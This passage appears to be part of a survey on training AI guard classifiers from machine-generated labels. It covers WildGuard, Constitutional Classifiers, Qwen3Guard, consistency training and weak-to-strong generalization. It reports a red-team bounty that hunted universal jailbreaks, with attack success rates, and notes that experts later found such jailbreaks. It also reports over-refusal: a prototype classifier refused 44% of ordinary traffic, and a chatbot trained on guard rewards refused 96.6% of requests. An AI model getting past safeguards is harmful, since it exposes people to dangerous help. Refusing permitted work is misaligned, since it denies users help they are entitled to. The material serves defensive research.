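| Main source of labels | red team | GPT-4 | annotators, with a model jury for responses |
| F1, prompts in WildGuard's test | 56.0% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| F1, responses in WildGuard's test | 50.5% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| F1, responses in XSTest | 82.0% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
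| F1, prompts in OpenAI's moderation test | 75.8% | 72.1% | 77.0% |

WildGuard is clearly best on two of the four rows and nearly ties with Aegis 2.0 on a third, for responses. Two of these three rows come from WildGuard's own test. On OpenAI's test, Llama Guard scored higher than WildGuard, though it was trained on about 10,500 human-labelled examples and WildGuard on eight times as many, mostly machine-labelled. The models also have different base models and definitions of harm, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the labels.

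### Labels fixed before the text exists

The Aegis jury judged existing responses. A developer can also ask a model to write a harmful or harmless example and use the instruction as the label. RLCD labels pairs of answers this way, using two opposed prompts.

Labels that a model assigns by judging a text tend to be wrong when the text is hard to judge. A label fixed before the text is written is wrong when the writing model does not follow its instructions, for example because its safety training makes it refuse. WildGuard's pipeline combined the two approaches by checking whether GPT-4's judgement matched the instruction.

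Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts meant to be harmful, and 100 of them turn out harmless. Filtering them with a judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds would keep 810 harmful texts and 10 harmless ones, which cuts the share of wrong labels from 10% to 1.2%. But the 90 harmful texts that the judge rejects are probably the subtle ones, so the remaining examples would also be easier to classify.

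Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built Anthropic's guard models mainly on labels fixed in advance. The classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a subject on which real examples are both scarce and dangerous to collect. The method has four steps:

1. Developers write a constitution, here a list of harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is on the harmful list and explaining high-school chemistry is on the harmless one.
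2. A model trained to be helpful but not harmless writes prompts for every category, followed by harmful and harmless responses. Another model removes accidental refusals.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also generates new attacks for training.
4. Language models learn to classify prompts and responses from these examples, along with a pool of ordinary harmless text.

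If a new threat appears, developers can add a category and generate new data without recruiting annotators. The harmless list matters as much as the harmful one, because the classifiers use it to learn the boundary between harmful and harmless content.

### Robustness, refusals and cost

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to nearly all of ten forbidden questions. They submitted 113 reports, but in none of them did they get answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

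For the next version, which covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of harmless categories, adjusted the thresholds, added more kinds of rewriting and switched to a smaller base model. This version blocked over 95% of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, while the chatbot's own safety training blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

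Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the compute required much further. The older system scored prompts and responses separately. They replaced it with an exchange classifier, which scores a response together with its prompt, and added a first-stage classifier that needs less compute and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the chatbot's internal activity and takes almost no compute to run. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

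| System | Safeguard compute, relative to the older system | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

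A serious weakness here is an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The saving in compute is certain, but the ranking by robustness is based on very few serious weaknesses. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about four, so finding only one could partly be luck. Expert attackers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two exchange classifiers, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

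Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refusals may be false alarms. If one exchange in 100,000 were a genuine attempt to get help with such a weapon, those 100,000 exchanges would produce 50 refusals, at least 49 of them mistaken. An operator may accept that for a catastrophic harm, but would probably want better precision for milder ones.

Cunningham and colleagues also trained probes on two kinds of machine label, either those the synthetic pipeline had fixed in advance or soft labels from a larger classifier, and got similar results. In *Constitutional AI*, soft labels had worked much better than hard ones. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the larger classifier was itself built with the constitutional method and probably reproduced many of the pipeline's labels.

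### One label for a whole exchange

Constitutional classifiers can stop a response while the chatbot is still writing it. This requires a score at every token, but the training labels cover only complete exchanges. Giving every token the label of its exchange creates systematic errors, because a harmful answer usually begins with harmless words. If the same opening appears in equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges, ordinary training pushes the predicted probability of harm for that opening towards one half.

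Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by weighting the tokens. If *z*ₜ is the probe's score for token *t*, averaged over 16 tokens to smooth out isolated spikes, the weight of that token's error in training is

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens in the exchange)

If a harmful exchange has two tokens, an innocent one scoring −4 and a dangerous one scoring 3, their weights are about 0.001 and 0.999, so the wrong label on the innocent token has almost no effect. In a harmless exchange, the highest-scoring token gets most of the weight, which heavily penalises a false alarm. The weighting and the smoothing each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

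*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) corrects token labels during training. Every token starts with the label of its sentence as a pseudo-label. The method keeps an average internal representation of the tokens that the classifier most confidently labels safe, and another for unsafe ones. It gradually shifts each token's pseudo-label towards the class whose average is closer to that token's representation. On 2,694 hand-labelled tokens, the resulting classifier had an F1 of 84.7%. This is only about six points higher than a program would have scored by labelling every token unsafe, since 1,745 of the tokens were unsafe.

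### Models that relabel one another's data

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes guard models trained on more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and many by machines. Language models wrote new prompts from a set of samples, often in pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" so that the guard would not learn to treat "make" as a warning sign. Base models without safety training supplied many of the unsafe responses. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and the combined labels reached an F1 above 90% on a human-labelled sample. Machine translation extended the data to 15 more languages.

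Definitions of harm vary, so the team added a "controversial" class for texts whose label depends on the policy. Few examples had that label to begin with. The team found more by exploiting the fact that the mix of training examples affects how permissive a guard model becomes:

1. They split the data into two halves.
2. On one half, they trained a strict model and a loose model, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
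3. Both models labelled the other half. A text on which they disagreed became "controversial".
4. The halves then swapped roles.

In another round of relabelling across the two halves of the data, a larger Qwen model corrected further mistakes, which raised average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Splitting the data guards against confirmation bias but works less well against systematic errors. The same labellers labelled both halves, so a mistake they made regularly would appear in each and could survive the relabelling.

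An operator can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), and the choice has a large effect on F1. On prompts in the first Aegis dataset, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On ToxicChat, a human-labelled set of real conversations between users and chatbots, its F1 was 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode.

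The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0% on seven English prompt tests, using whichever mode did better on each test. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, an earlier guard model. The advantage on responses does not depend on switching modes, since strict mode alone averages 83.6%, compared with 79.9% for WildGuard.

The same guard can also supply the reward for training a chatbot. The Qwen Team trained a small model with a reward only for responses that Qwen3Guard classified as safe. WildGuard then classified all of the trained model's responses as safe, but the model's refusal rate had risen from 12.9% to 96.6%. Adding a helpfulness score and a refusal penalty to the reward brought the refusal rate down to 5.3%. WildGuard still classified 98.1% of responses as safe, but a large Qwen model classified only 86.5% as safe.

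### Guard models of 2026

Training sets have kept growing. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, Google's ShieldGemma used 10,500 examples in 2024, while YuFeng-XGuard used 2.8 million in 2026. Much of this data is in-house, so outsiders cannot check the labels. Model size still matters even with more data. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 83.6, one point above the Qwen3Guard model of the same size in loose mode but below the 87.1 of the 8-billion-parameter one.

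Other developers have concentrated on rules and synthetic data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the constitutional approach to a multilingual model that anyone can download, and stresses that a guard's usefulness is limited by the policy boundary it learns. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small models at JPMorgan Chase for risks specific to one application, such as a chatbot that drifts off topic. They generated synthetic examples with a method modelled on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The small models did better than large ones given only written instructions.

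*BARRED* (2026) trains a guard from only a written policy and a few unlabelled examples. The main obstacles it identifies are that synthetic examples tend to lack variety and that language models' labels for them are noisy. Its pipeline has models debate the examples to improve them, and the resulting small guards were more accurate than much larger general models. LLaDA-Guard, the model in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), instead learned from existing public safety datasets, which saves labelling but can carry mistakes in those datasets into the new model.

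### From synthetic training to real conversations

Synthetic data can supply thousands of examples of a harm that annotators would meet only a few times, but only if someone thinks to request them. Ghosh and colleagues compared the topics in their data with those in WildGuard's and found that WildGuard's dataset, despite its size, represented child sexual abuse and suicide poorly. Synthetic prompts may also be more explicit and more alike than those of real users. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers improved as they added more kinds of rewriting to the training data, which suggests that the data had lacked variety.

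The clearest evidence on transfer comes from WildGuard. Rao and colleagues retrained it without the 1,888 prompts from real conversations, about 2% of the data. F1 for prompts fell only from 88.9% to 88.7% on their own test, but from 70.8% to about 60.5% on ToxicChat. A developer who tested only on synthetic prompts would not have noticed the larger drop.

The labels on those 1,888 prompts came from OpenAI's moderation tool, which itself scored only 25.4% on ToxicChat, so the benefit may have come more from the text than from the labels. WildGuard may instead have learned a looser definition of harm from the tool's permissive labels, which would help on ToxicChat. But a looser definition should also help on OpenAI's own test, which is permissive too, and the average over the five public tests fell by only 2.2 points, nearly all of it due to the drop on ToxicChat. Unless gains and losses on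 the other tests cancelled out, exposure to real prompts is the better explanation.

A low score on ToxicChat does not by itself prove that synthetic training failed. Xuan and colleagues trained their classifier on WildGuard's data and measured an F1 of 95.1% on XSTest's prompts but only 66.5% on ToxicChat. Llama Guard, which was trained on human labels, scored 61.6% on ToxicChat, and GPT-4 scored 68.3%. Part of the difficulty is the definition of harm, as the 14-point difference between Qwen3Guard's two modes shows. Later work has also used WildGuard's data for semi-supervised training, where the same gap between synthetic and real prompts could arise.

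Constitutional classifiers transferred to attacks written by people. In a sample of prompts from the reward programme, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the chatbot's own safety training alone and 0.5% against the prototype with both classifiers. The prototype did worse on ordinary traffic, where its refusal rate was 44%. This was partly deliberate, because the developers had set the thresholds for robustness. They set the thresholds of later versions using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Even with synthetic training text, they still needed real text, though much less of it and without a label on every item.

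The low refusal rates that followed concern only false alarms. Neither Anthropic study measured how many harmful requests in ordinary traffic the classifiers missed.

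## Few labels and many unlabelled prompts: consistency training, 2023 to 2025

Companies that run chatbots have far more real prompts than anyone could label. Self-training can use these prompts, but its confidence threshold mostly keeps texts that the teacher already classifies easily, so each pseudo-label adds little. Consistency training tries to get more out of the same pseudo-label. It assumes that rewording a text doesn't change its correct label, and trains the model to give both versions the same label.

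### The FixMatch loss

The best-known version began with images. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, process each unlabelled image in three steps:

1. The model classifies a lightly altered copy, for example one flipped left to right or shifted slightly.
2. If the likeliest class has a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the image adds nothing to this round of training.
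3. The model classifies a heavily distorted copy of the same image, and training moves this second prediction towards the pseudo-label.

As in plain pseudo-labelling, the loss has two terms:

total loss = *L*ₛ + *λ* × *L*ᵤ

The first term, *L*ₛ, is the ordinary loss on labelled items, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The second term, *L*ᵤ, averages over all the unlabelled items in the batch. An item that passed the threshold contributes −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model assigns to the pseudo-label when given the distorted copy, and every other item contributes zero. The weight *λ* balances the two terms. Sohn and colleagues set it to 1 and put seven unlabelled images in each batch for every labelled one.

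For text, a rewording replaces the distorted image. Suppose a guard model gives a prompt a 97% probability of being harmful but gives its rewording only 60%. The prompt then adds −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, to the loss. Plain pseudo-labelling would compare the label with the prediction on the original wording, so the loss would be −ln 0.97, or about 0.03, and the model would learn almost nothing from the prompt. If the original had scored 90%, the prompt would have added nothing to the loss under FixMatch.

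Lee raised the weight on the pseudo-labels gradually during training. Sohn and colleagues could keep it constant, probably because few predictions reach the 0.95 confidence threshold early on, so the pseudo-label loss starts small. With 250 labelled images in ten classes, FixMatch had an error of 5.1%, compared with 49.8% for plain pseudo-labelling. With 4,000 labelled images, the errors were 4.3% and 16.1%.

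### MarginMatch and MultiMatch

FixMatch accepts a pseudo-label if the model is confident at that moment, even if it was confident of a different label one pass earlier. *MarginMatch* (2023) adds a filter based on the model's past predictions. After each pass through the data, it records a margin for every text. The margin is the model's raw score for the pseudo-label minus its highest raw score for any other class. A text is used for training only if the running average of its margins exceeds a threshold.

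With two classes, the margin is the logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 95% corresponds to a margin of ln 19, or about 2.9. Suppose a prompt's margins for "harmful" over four passes are −2, −1, −2 and 4. The fourth margin corresponds to a probability of 98%, so FixMatch would accept the label on that pass. The average margin is −0.25, so even a threshold of zero on the average would exclude the label.

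*MultiMatch* (Sirbu, Popovici and colleagues, 2025) gives one model three classification heads, separate final layers that each make a prediction. Each head learns from the pseudo-labels of the other two. If both pseudo-labels pass the margin filter and agree, the text gets full weight. If only one passes, the text is probably harder and gets a different weight that the developer chooses. If both pass but disagree, or neither passes, the head skips the text. At least one of the two must also exceed a confidence threshold, which adapts to each class during training. In tests on text classification with highly imbalanced classes, MultiMatch beat the next best method by 3.26%.

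### When a rewording changes the label

All three methods assume that the alteration leaves the true class unchanged. A photo of a ship still shows a ship after a flip, but changing one word can turn an insult into a harmless remark. If 5% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and 10% of the rewordings change the true class, about 14% of the reworded copies have a wrong label. The added errors are likely to be systematic, because rewording tools fail repeatedly on the same words.

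Leite, Scarton and Silva (2023), in *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks*, tested the assumption with five pre-trained BERT-type models, from DistilBERT (66 million parameters) to RoBERTa-large (354 million). They trained each model on OLID, the tweets also used as the starting point for SOLID, and separately on ConvAbuse, a set of conversations in which some users abuse a chatbot. For unlabelled text, they collected 365,456 tweets by searching for common words such as "in" and "not".

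Leite and colleagues used the teacher model to label the tweets and removed those with a confidence below 0.80. They then randomly deleted tweets from the larger class until there were equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive tweets. For the "noisy" version, they added a reworded copy of every remaining tweet, with the same label. They tried three kinds of rewording: replacing 30% of the words with synonyms from a dictionary, swapping 30% of the words with their neighbours, and backtranslation from English into German and back. Unlike in FixMatch, the teacher labels all the tweets before the student trains, but the procedure relies on the same assumption.

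Plain self-training raised macro F1 by 0.2 to 1.5 points for every model on both datasets. The table shows the gains averaged over the five models.

| Gain in macro F1 over gold labels alone | OLID | ConvAbuse |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |
| With synonyms | 0.7 points | 0.9 points |
| With backtranslation | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |

Rewording the text usually reduced the gain from self-training. Plain self-training did at least as well as every noisy version in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were RoBERTa-large on both datasets and DistilBERT on ConvAbuse, which explains the slightly higher average for synonyms on ConvAbuse. The table leaves out word swaps because their published scores and standard deviations are identical to those for synonyms in nine of ten cases, which may be a copying error. The differences between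 methods are often no larger than the variation between training runs, so it is unclear whether rewording hurt performance. But the reworded copies doubled the amount of pseudo-labelled text and brought little or no improvement.

To find out why, Leite and colleagues ran the first teacher on the tweets before and after rewording. Its prediction changed for 23.8% of the tweets after backtranslation, 23.5% after synonym replacement and 23.3% after word swaps. Roughly as many changed from offensive to inoffensive as the reverse. Backtranslation turned "Wooooow what the fuck" into "Wooooow, what the hell?", which no longer counted as offensive. Swapping words turned "Man that is terrible" into "That man is terrible", which counted as offensive. Synonym replacement put an obscenity into a friendly tweet that promised to "love you forever".

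These percentages don't show how often the true class changed, because nobody labelled the reworded tweets by hand. Some of the changes were mistakes by the teacher. For example, it classed "I HATE ALL OF YOU" as offensive but not "ALL I HATE OF YOU". In such cases the copied label is right, and training on it makes the student less sensitive to word order, which is the purpose of the method. The three tools alter text in very different ways but changed the prediction about equally often, so such mistakes may account for much of the total.

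More varied rewordings did not help either. Backtranslation enlarged the vocabulary of the unlabelled tweets by 39.5%, compared with 9.0% for synonyms and 4.7% for word swaps, but it never achieved the best score. Leite and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which rewording slightly improved news and sentiment classification, while backtranslation lowered accuracy on hate speech by 2.3%. They suggest leaving offensive words unchanged or replacing them only with other offensive words. For abuse without offensive words, they propose asking a language model to rewrite the text while preserving what makes it offensive.

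### Rewordings that keep the intent

Two years later, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, tried language models for the rewording. They instructed the models to find words or phrases that might have a harmful connotation, replace them with others that keep the malicious intent, and lightly paraphrase the rest. Ordinary chatbots might refuse to do this, so they used two small uncensored models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model reworded every text once, and they picked one of the two versions at random during training. For comparison, they also backtranslated the texts through Russian, German, French and Romanian.

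The classifier was DeBERTa-v3, a language model with about 180 million parameters. The text came from the WildGuard dataset, which was written mostly by language models. The text consisted of 77,013 prompts and, for a separate task, 34,038 prompts with responses. Dinută and colleagues kept the labels of 200 or 2,000 examples, half of them harmful, and treated the rest of the training set as unlabelled. They trained with FixMatch, MarginMatch and MultiMatch, and averaged each result over three random choices of the labelled examples.

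The table gives the F1 for harmful items on WildGuard's human-labelled test set. The share of the gap closed is the gain from the unlabelled text divided by the gain from having all the labels. With 200 labelled prompts, this is (0.795 − 0.748) / (0.870 − 0.748), or about 39%.

| | 200 labels | 2,000 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, labelled examples only | 0.748 | 0.828 | 0.870 |
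| Prompts, best result with unlabelled text | 0.795 | 0.856 | – |
| Share of the gap closed | 39% | 67% | – |
| Responses, labelled examples only | 0.586 | 0.689 | 0.721 |
| Responses, best result with unlabelled text | 0.611 | 0.709 | – |
| Share of the gap closed | 19% | 63% | – |

Unlabelled text added 4.7 points for prompts with 200 labels and 2.8 with 2,000. The shares in the second column are higher because the remaining gap was much smaller with 2,000 labels. Extra labels helped more than unlabelled text did. Going from 200 to 2,000 labels raised the score for prompts by 8.0 points without any unlabelled text. A trial with 20,000 labels brought no significant improvement over 2,000 for this small classifier.

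GPT-4 supplied much of WildGuard's labelling, so "all labels" is also a weaker standard than it sounds. Dinută and colleagues set aside 8,557 labelled prompts for validation. If they used these to choose settings or the best version of a model, the method needed far more than 200 labels.

For prompts, the rewording method mattered more than the algorithm. Averaged over the three algorithms, rewording by language models beat backtranslation by 2.3 points with 200 labels and 1.4 points with 2,000. With 2,000 labels and language-model rewording, the three algorithms scored within 0.2 points of one another, so the extra steps in MarginMatch and MultiMatch had no measurable benefit. Dinută and colleagues found that backtranslations either stayed too close to the original or changed its meaning completely, especially when translated through Russian.

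For responses, backtranslation scored best at both sizes. The small rewriting models sometimes paraphrased poorly, and Dinută and colleagues attribute the weaker results with 200 labels to the resulting noise.

Rewriting 77,000 prompts with each of two language models takes about 154,000 generations. A model that can find the harmful phrase in a prompt and replace it with an equally harmful one can already recognise a good deal of harmful content, so the same models could have labelled each prompt directly, with half as many outputs and much shorter ones. Dinută and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from consistency training and how much from the rewriting models' ability to recognise harm.

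### Results on other test sets

Dinută and colleagues also tested the classifiers on data from outside WildGuard: OpenAI's moderation set for prompts, XSTest for responses, and Aegis 2.0 for both. With two sizes of labelled set, three algorithms and two kinds of rewording, this gives 72 comparisons with a classifier trained only on the labelled examples. The classifiers that were also trained on unlabelled text did better in 22 of 24 comparisons on WildGuard's own test and in 20 of 48 on the others.

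Semi-supervised training failed most clearly on OpenAI's moderation set. Training on 2,000 labels and no unlabelled text gave an F1 of 0.659. All six semi-supervised versions scored lower, between 0.579 and 0.630, and the three that used rewording by language models scored lowest. MultiMatch with this rewording scored 0.589 with 200 labels and 0.585 with 2,000, although its score on WildGuard's test rose by six points with the extra labels.

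Dinută and colleagues offer two explanations: the classifier is small, and the labelled and unlabelled text came from the same dataset. The second fits the pattern well. Consistency training exposes the classifier to more text like WildGuard's, including its many jailbreaks, and the classifier may adapt to such text and do worse on other kinds. If so, more varied unlabelled text should help, although nobody has tested this for guard models.

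For responses, the best version depended on the number of labels. With 200 labels, FixMatch with backtranslation did best on both XSTest (0.630, against 0.560 for training on labelled examples only) and Aegis 2.0 (0.640, against 0.566). With 2,000, the same combination scored below the classifier trained only on labelled examples on both tests, and MultiMatch with rewording by language models did best. Reporting the best of six versions therefore overstates what a developer could expect, because choosing the right version in advance would require gold labels from the text on which the guard model will run.

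### A pool already rich in harm

Half of the labelled examples were harmful, and harmful prompts were also plentiful in the unlabelled pool because WildGuard used language models to write them. Neither is true of real traffic. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.05%, a pool of 77,000 ChatGPT messages would contain about 39 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pseudo-Labeling with Class Distribution for Semi-supervised Text Classification*, warn that when the unlabelled text has a different, imbalanced mix of classes from the labelled text, pseudo-labels drift towards the most common class and the errors then spread. They recommend estimating the real mix and using it to correct the bias towards the common class. A guard model trained on pseudo-labels that drifted towards "harmless" would miss more of the rare harmful messages it was built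 to find.

Enriching the pool with a keyword search or an existing guard model would restore some balance but narrow the range of harms in it. Dinută and colleagues' results are close to a best case in this respect, because their pool already broadly covered 13 categories of harm.

### Letting a language model label the pool

If a language model already has to process every unlabelled text, it can also supply the first labels, and the classifier's training can try to correct them. In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, Rahman and Caragea (2025) train two small networks on such labels without discarding any. During training, they record for each text the average probability each network gives the language model's label, *c*, and how much that probability varies, *v*. One network weights each text by its partner's *c* + *v*, and the other by its partner's *c* − *v*. A text with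 *c* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.4 in both networks gets a weight of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, which keeps the two from learning the same mistakes. A clear text, with a high *c* and a low *v*, counts heavily in both.

The method achieved the best results on four of five general benchmarks, which covered material such as film reviews and news topics. It was also more accurate on four of the five than the language models that had supplied the labels. None of the benchmarks concerned harmful content. The method still needs a few human labels to estimate the first weights and to fine-tune the networks at the end.

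### Learning from two mixed sets

Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, use the language model's labels only to split the texts into two sets, those labelled harmful and those labelled harmless. They do not try to work out which labels are right. Both sets contain a mix of harmful and harmless texts, but the first should contain a larger share of harmful ones. The method is called unlabelled-unlabelled (UU) learning because it treats neither set as correctly labelled.

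Suppose a share *θ*₁ of the first set and a share *θ*₂ of the second are truly harmful. Take any quantity that can be averaged over texts, such as how often a new classifier flags them. Let *H* be its average over harmful texts and *S* its average over harmless ones. The averages over the two sets are then

*A*₁ = *θ*₁*H* + (1 − *θ*₁)*S*

*A*₂ = *θ*₂*H* + (1 − *θ*₂)*S*

Anyone can measure *A*₁ and *A*₂ without gold labels. If the shares are known, two equations with two unknowns give

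*H* = [(1 − *θ*₂)*A*₁ − (1 − *θ*₁)*A*₂] / (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)

*S* = [*θ*₁*A*₂ − *θ*₂*A*₁] / (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)

Suppose 80% of the first set and 10% of the second are harmful, and a new classifier flags 73% of the first and 13.5% of the second. Then *H* is (0.9 × 0.73 − 0.2 × 0.135) / 0.7 = 0.9, and *S* is (0.8 × 0.135 − 0.1 × 0.73) / 0.7 = 0.05. The classifier therefore catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, although nobody knows which texts are harmful.

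Training applies the same equations to the loss. One estimates the average loss on truly harmful texts, the other estimates it on harmless texts, and the total is their sum weighted by the base rate. Because each estimate involves a subtraction, it can fall below zero on a finite sample, and a network can then lower the total by memorising the data. The "robust" version multiplies any negative estimate by −0.001, which makes it a small positive number, so pushing an estimate further below zero no longer lowers the total.

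After training, the new classifier relabels all the texts, which gives two purer sets for the next round. As *θ*₁ approaches 1 and *θ*₂ approaches 0, the loss approaches the ordinary supervised loss. One variant took the shares from 50 gold-labelled examples, and a reference variant took them from the full set of true labels.

One of the six tasks was to classify responses to questions as safe or dangerous, using a dataset of 164,236 items. Small open language models supplied the first labels, and the classifier was a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Accuracy rose steadily over five rounds, and the variant with 50 gold labels did about as well as the reference. Three other methods brought little or no improvement on this task: ordinary training on the language model's labels, a method that keeps only confident predictions, and one that learns the features of each class from a small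 labelled set. Asano and colleagues suggest that confidence filters fail when the first labels are too inaccurate. Full supervision reached an accuracy of 93.2%, but they show the results of UU learning only as curves, so the exact share of the gap it closed is unclear.

In the conference version of the work, Asano and colleagues also used the refined classifier to give feedback for a language model's safety training. In the poster, they describe this as successful AI feedback with minimal supervision, but they give no figures.

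The method works poorly when the two sets are similar. Both formulas divide by *θ*₁ − *θ*₂, so if the shares differ by only five percentage points, any sampling error in the numerator is multiplied by twenty. The rounds brought little improvement on a fake-news task where the first labels were about 60% accurate. But they helped on a protein task where that accuracy was only about 55%, so there is no clear minimum accuracy for the first labels.

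A more serious problem for harmful text is that the equations use the same *H* and *S* for both sets, which assumes that the harmful texts the language model missed resemble the ones it caught. The missed ones are likely to be subtler. Suppose that in the example above, the new classifier flags 95% of the harmful texts in the first set but only 20% of those in the second, and 5% of harmless texts in both. It would then flag 77% of the first set and 6.5% of the second. The formulas would give *H* = 97% and *S* = −3.6%, which is impossible for a false-alarm rate. If the first set holds 400 texts and the second 600, the true recall across both is only 83%. The correction handles labelling errors that are random within each class, but it can hide systematic ones.

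Fifty gold labels may also be far too few when harm is rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 tweets with a base rate of 0.6%, the labeller flagged 5,540, of which 570 were harmful. A random sample of 50 tweets would include about three flagged tweets and probably no harmful ones, in which case both shares would be zero and the formulas would divide by zero. Sampling flagged and unflagged tweets separately would help estimate the share among flagged tweets. But only 30 of the 94,460 unflagged tweets are harmful, so annotators would have to read about 3,150 of them, on average, to find one.

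## Strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones, from 2023

Machine labels usually come from a model at least as capable as the one that learns from them, as when GPT-4 labelled WildGuard's training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI instead had small language models label data for much larger ones, and measured whether the student could do better than its teacher. They expected future models to produce work that people cannot judge reliably, such as a million lines of complicated code, so the small models stood in for human teachers who are weaker than their students.

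If a strong model can outperform the weaker model that labelled its training data, a developer with only a few gold safety labels could train a small classifier on them and use it to label text for a large model. Rathi and Radford had some success using a 13-million-parameter model to label medical tokens for a larger one.

### Performance gap recovered

Each experiment involves three models:

1. A small pretrained model learns from gold labels on half of the data and becomes the teacher.
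2. The teacher labels the other half, and a larger pretrained model, the student, learns from those labels.
3. A copy of the larger model learns from gold labels instead. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

With a teacher at 70%, a student at 76% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 6/20, or 30%. The PGR is zero if the student only matches its teacher and negative if it does worse.

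Burns and colleagues tested pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | a confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
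| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when the gap is small | a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | about 10%, almost never above 20% | extra training on the text of the responses, which added 10 to 20 points |

The strong student models nearly always outperformed the weak teachers that labelled their training data, though there was no reason to expect this from plain training on those labels. The gain was smallest on reward modelling, the task closest to safety training. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone would probably work poorly for models well beyond human ability.

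### The confidence loss

Plain training pulls the student towards the teacher's label even when the student was right. The confidence loss also rewards the student for keeping to its own prediction. For each item, training moves the student's probability towards a blend of the two:

target = (1 − *α*) × teacher's probability + *α* × student's own verdict

The verdict is 1 if the student's probability exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight *α* starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

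Suppose a teacher gives a prompt a 30% probability of being harmful and the student gives it 80%. Plain training would pull the student's estimate down towards 30%. With *α* at 0.75 and a threshold below 80%, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training raises the student's estimate slightly instead. This is self-training with a teacher's label mixed in, and it has the same risk of confirmation bias. It helps only if the student's predictions are usually more accurate than the teacher's. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training.

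The threshold is a problem when harms are rare. Burns and colleagues set it so that half of each batch counted as positive, which suited their balanced datasets. In a batch of 1,000 random tweets with six hateful ones, the same rule would mark about 500 as hateful. For unbalanced classes, Burns and colleagues advise estimating the right share from the teacher's predictions, but a weak teacher may get that share badly wrong. In the earlier example, the labeller flagged 5.5% of the tweets when only 0.6% were hateful.

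Two familiar remedies did little in these experiments. Keeping only the teacher's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. Training the student to give a text and its rephrasing the same label did not improve results on the language datasets where Burns and colleagues tried it.

### A safety test with GPT-2

In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) applied the method to harmful text. They trained the medium version of GPT-2 to recognise unsafe prompts, using labels from the small version. Both models date from 2019 and are tiny by current standards. The data consisted of 6,421 unsafe prompts from two existing collections and 5,047 safe prompts, which they generated with ChatGPT because the collections had too few.

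A separate test used GPT-2 and its 2018 predecessor, GPT-1. A teacher model wrote continuations of sentences from the web, and a student model learned to imitate them. An automatic tool then scored how toxic each model's own continuations were.

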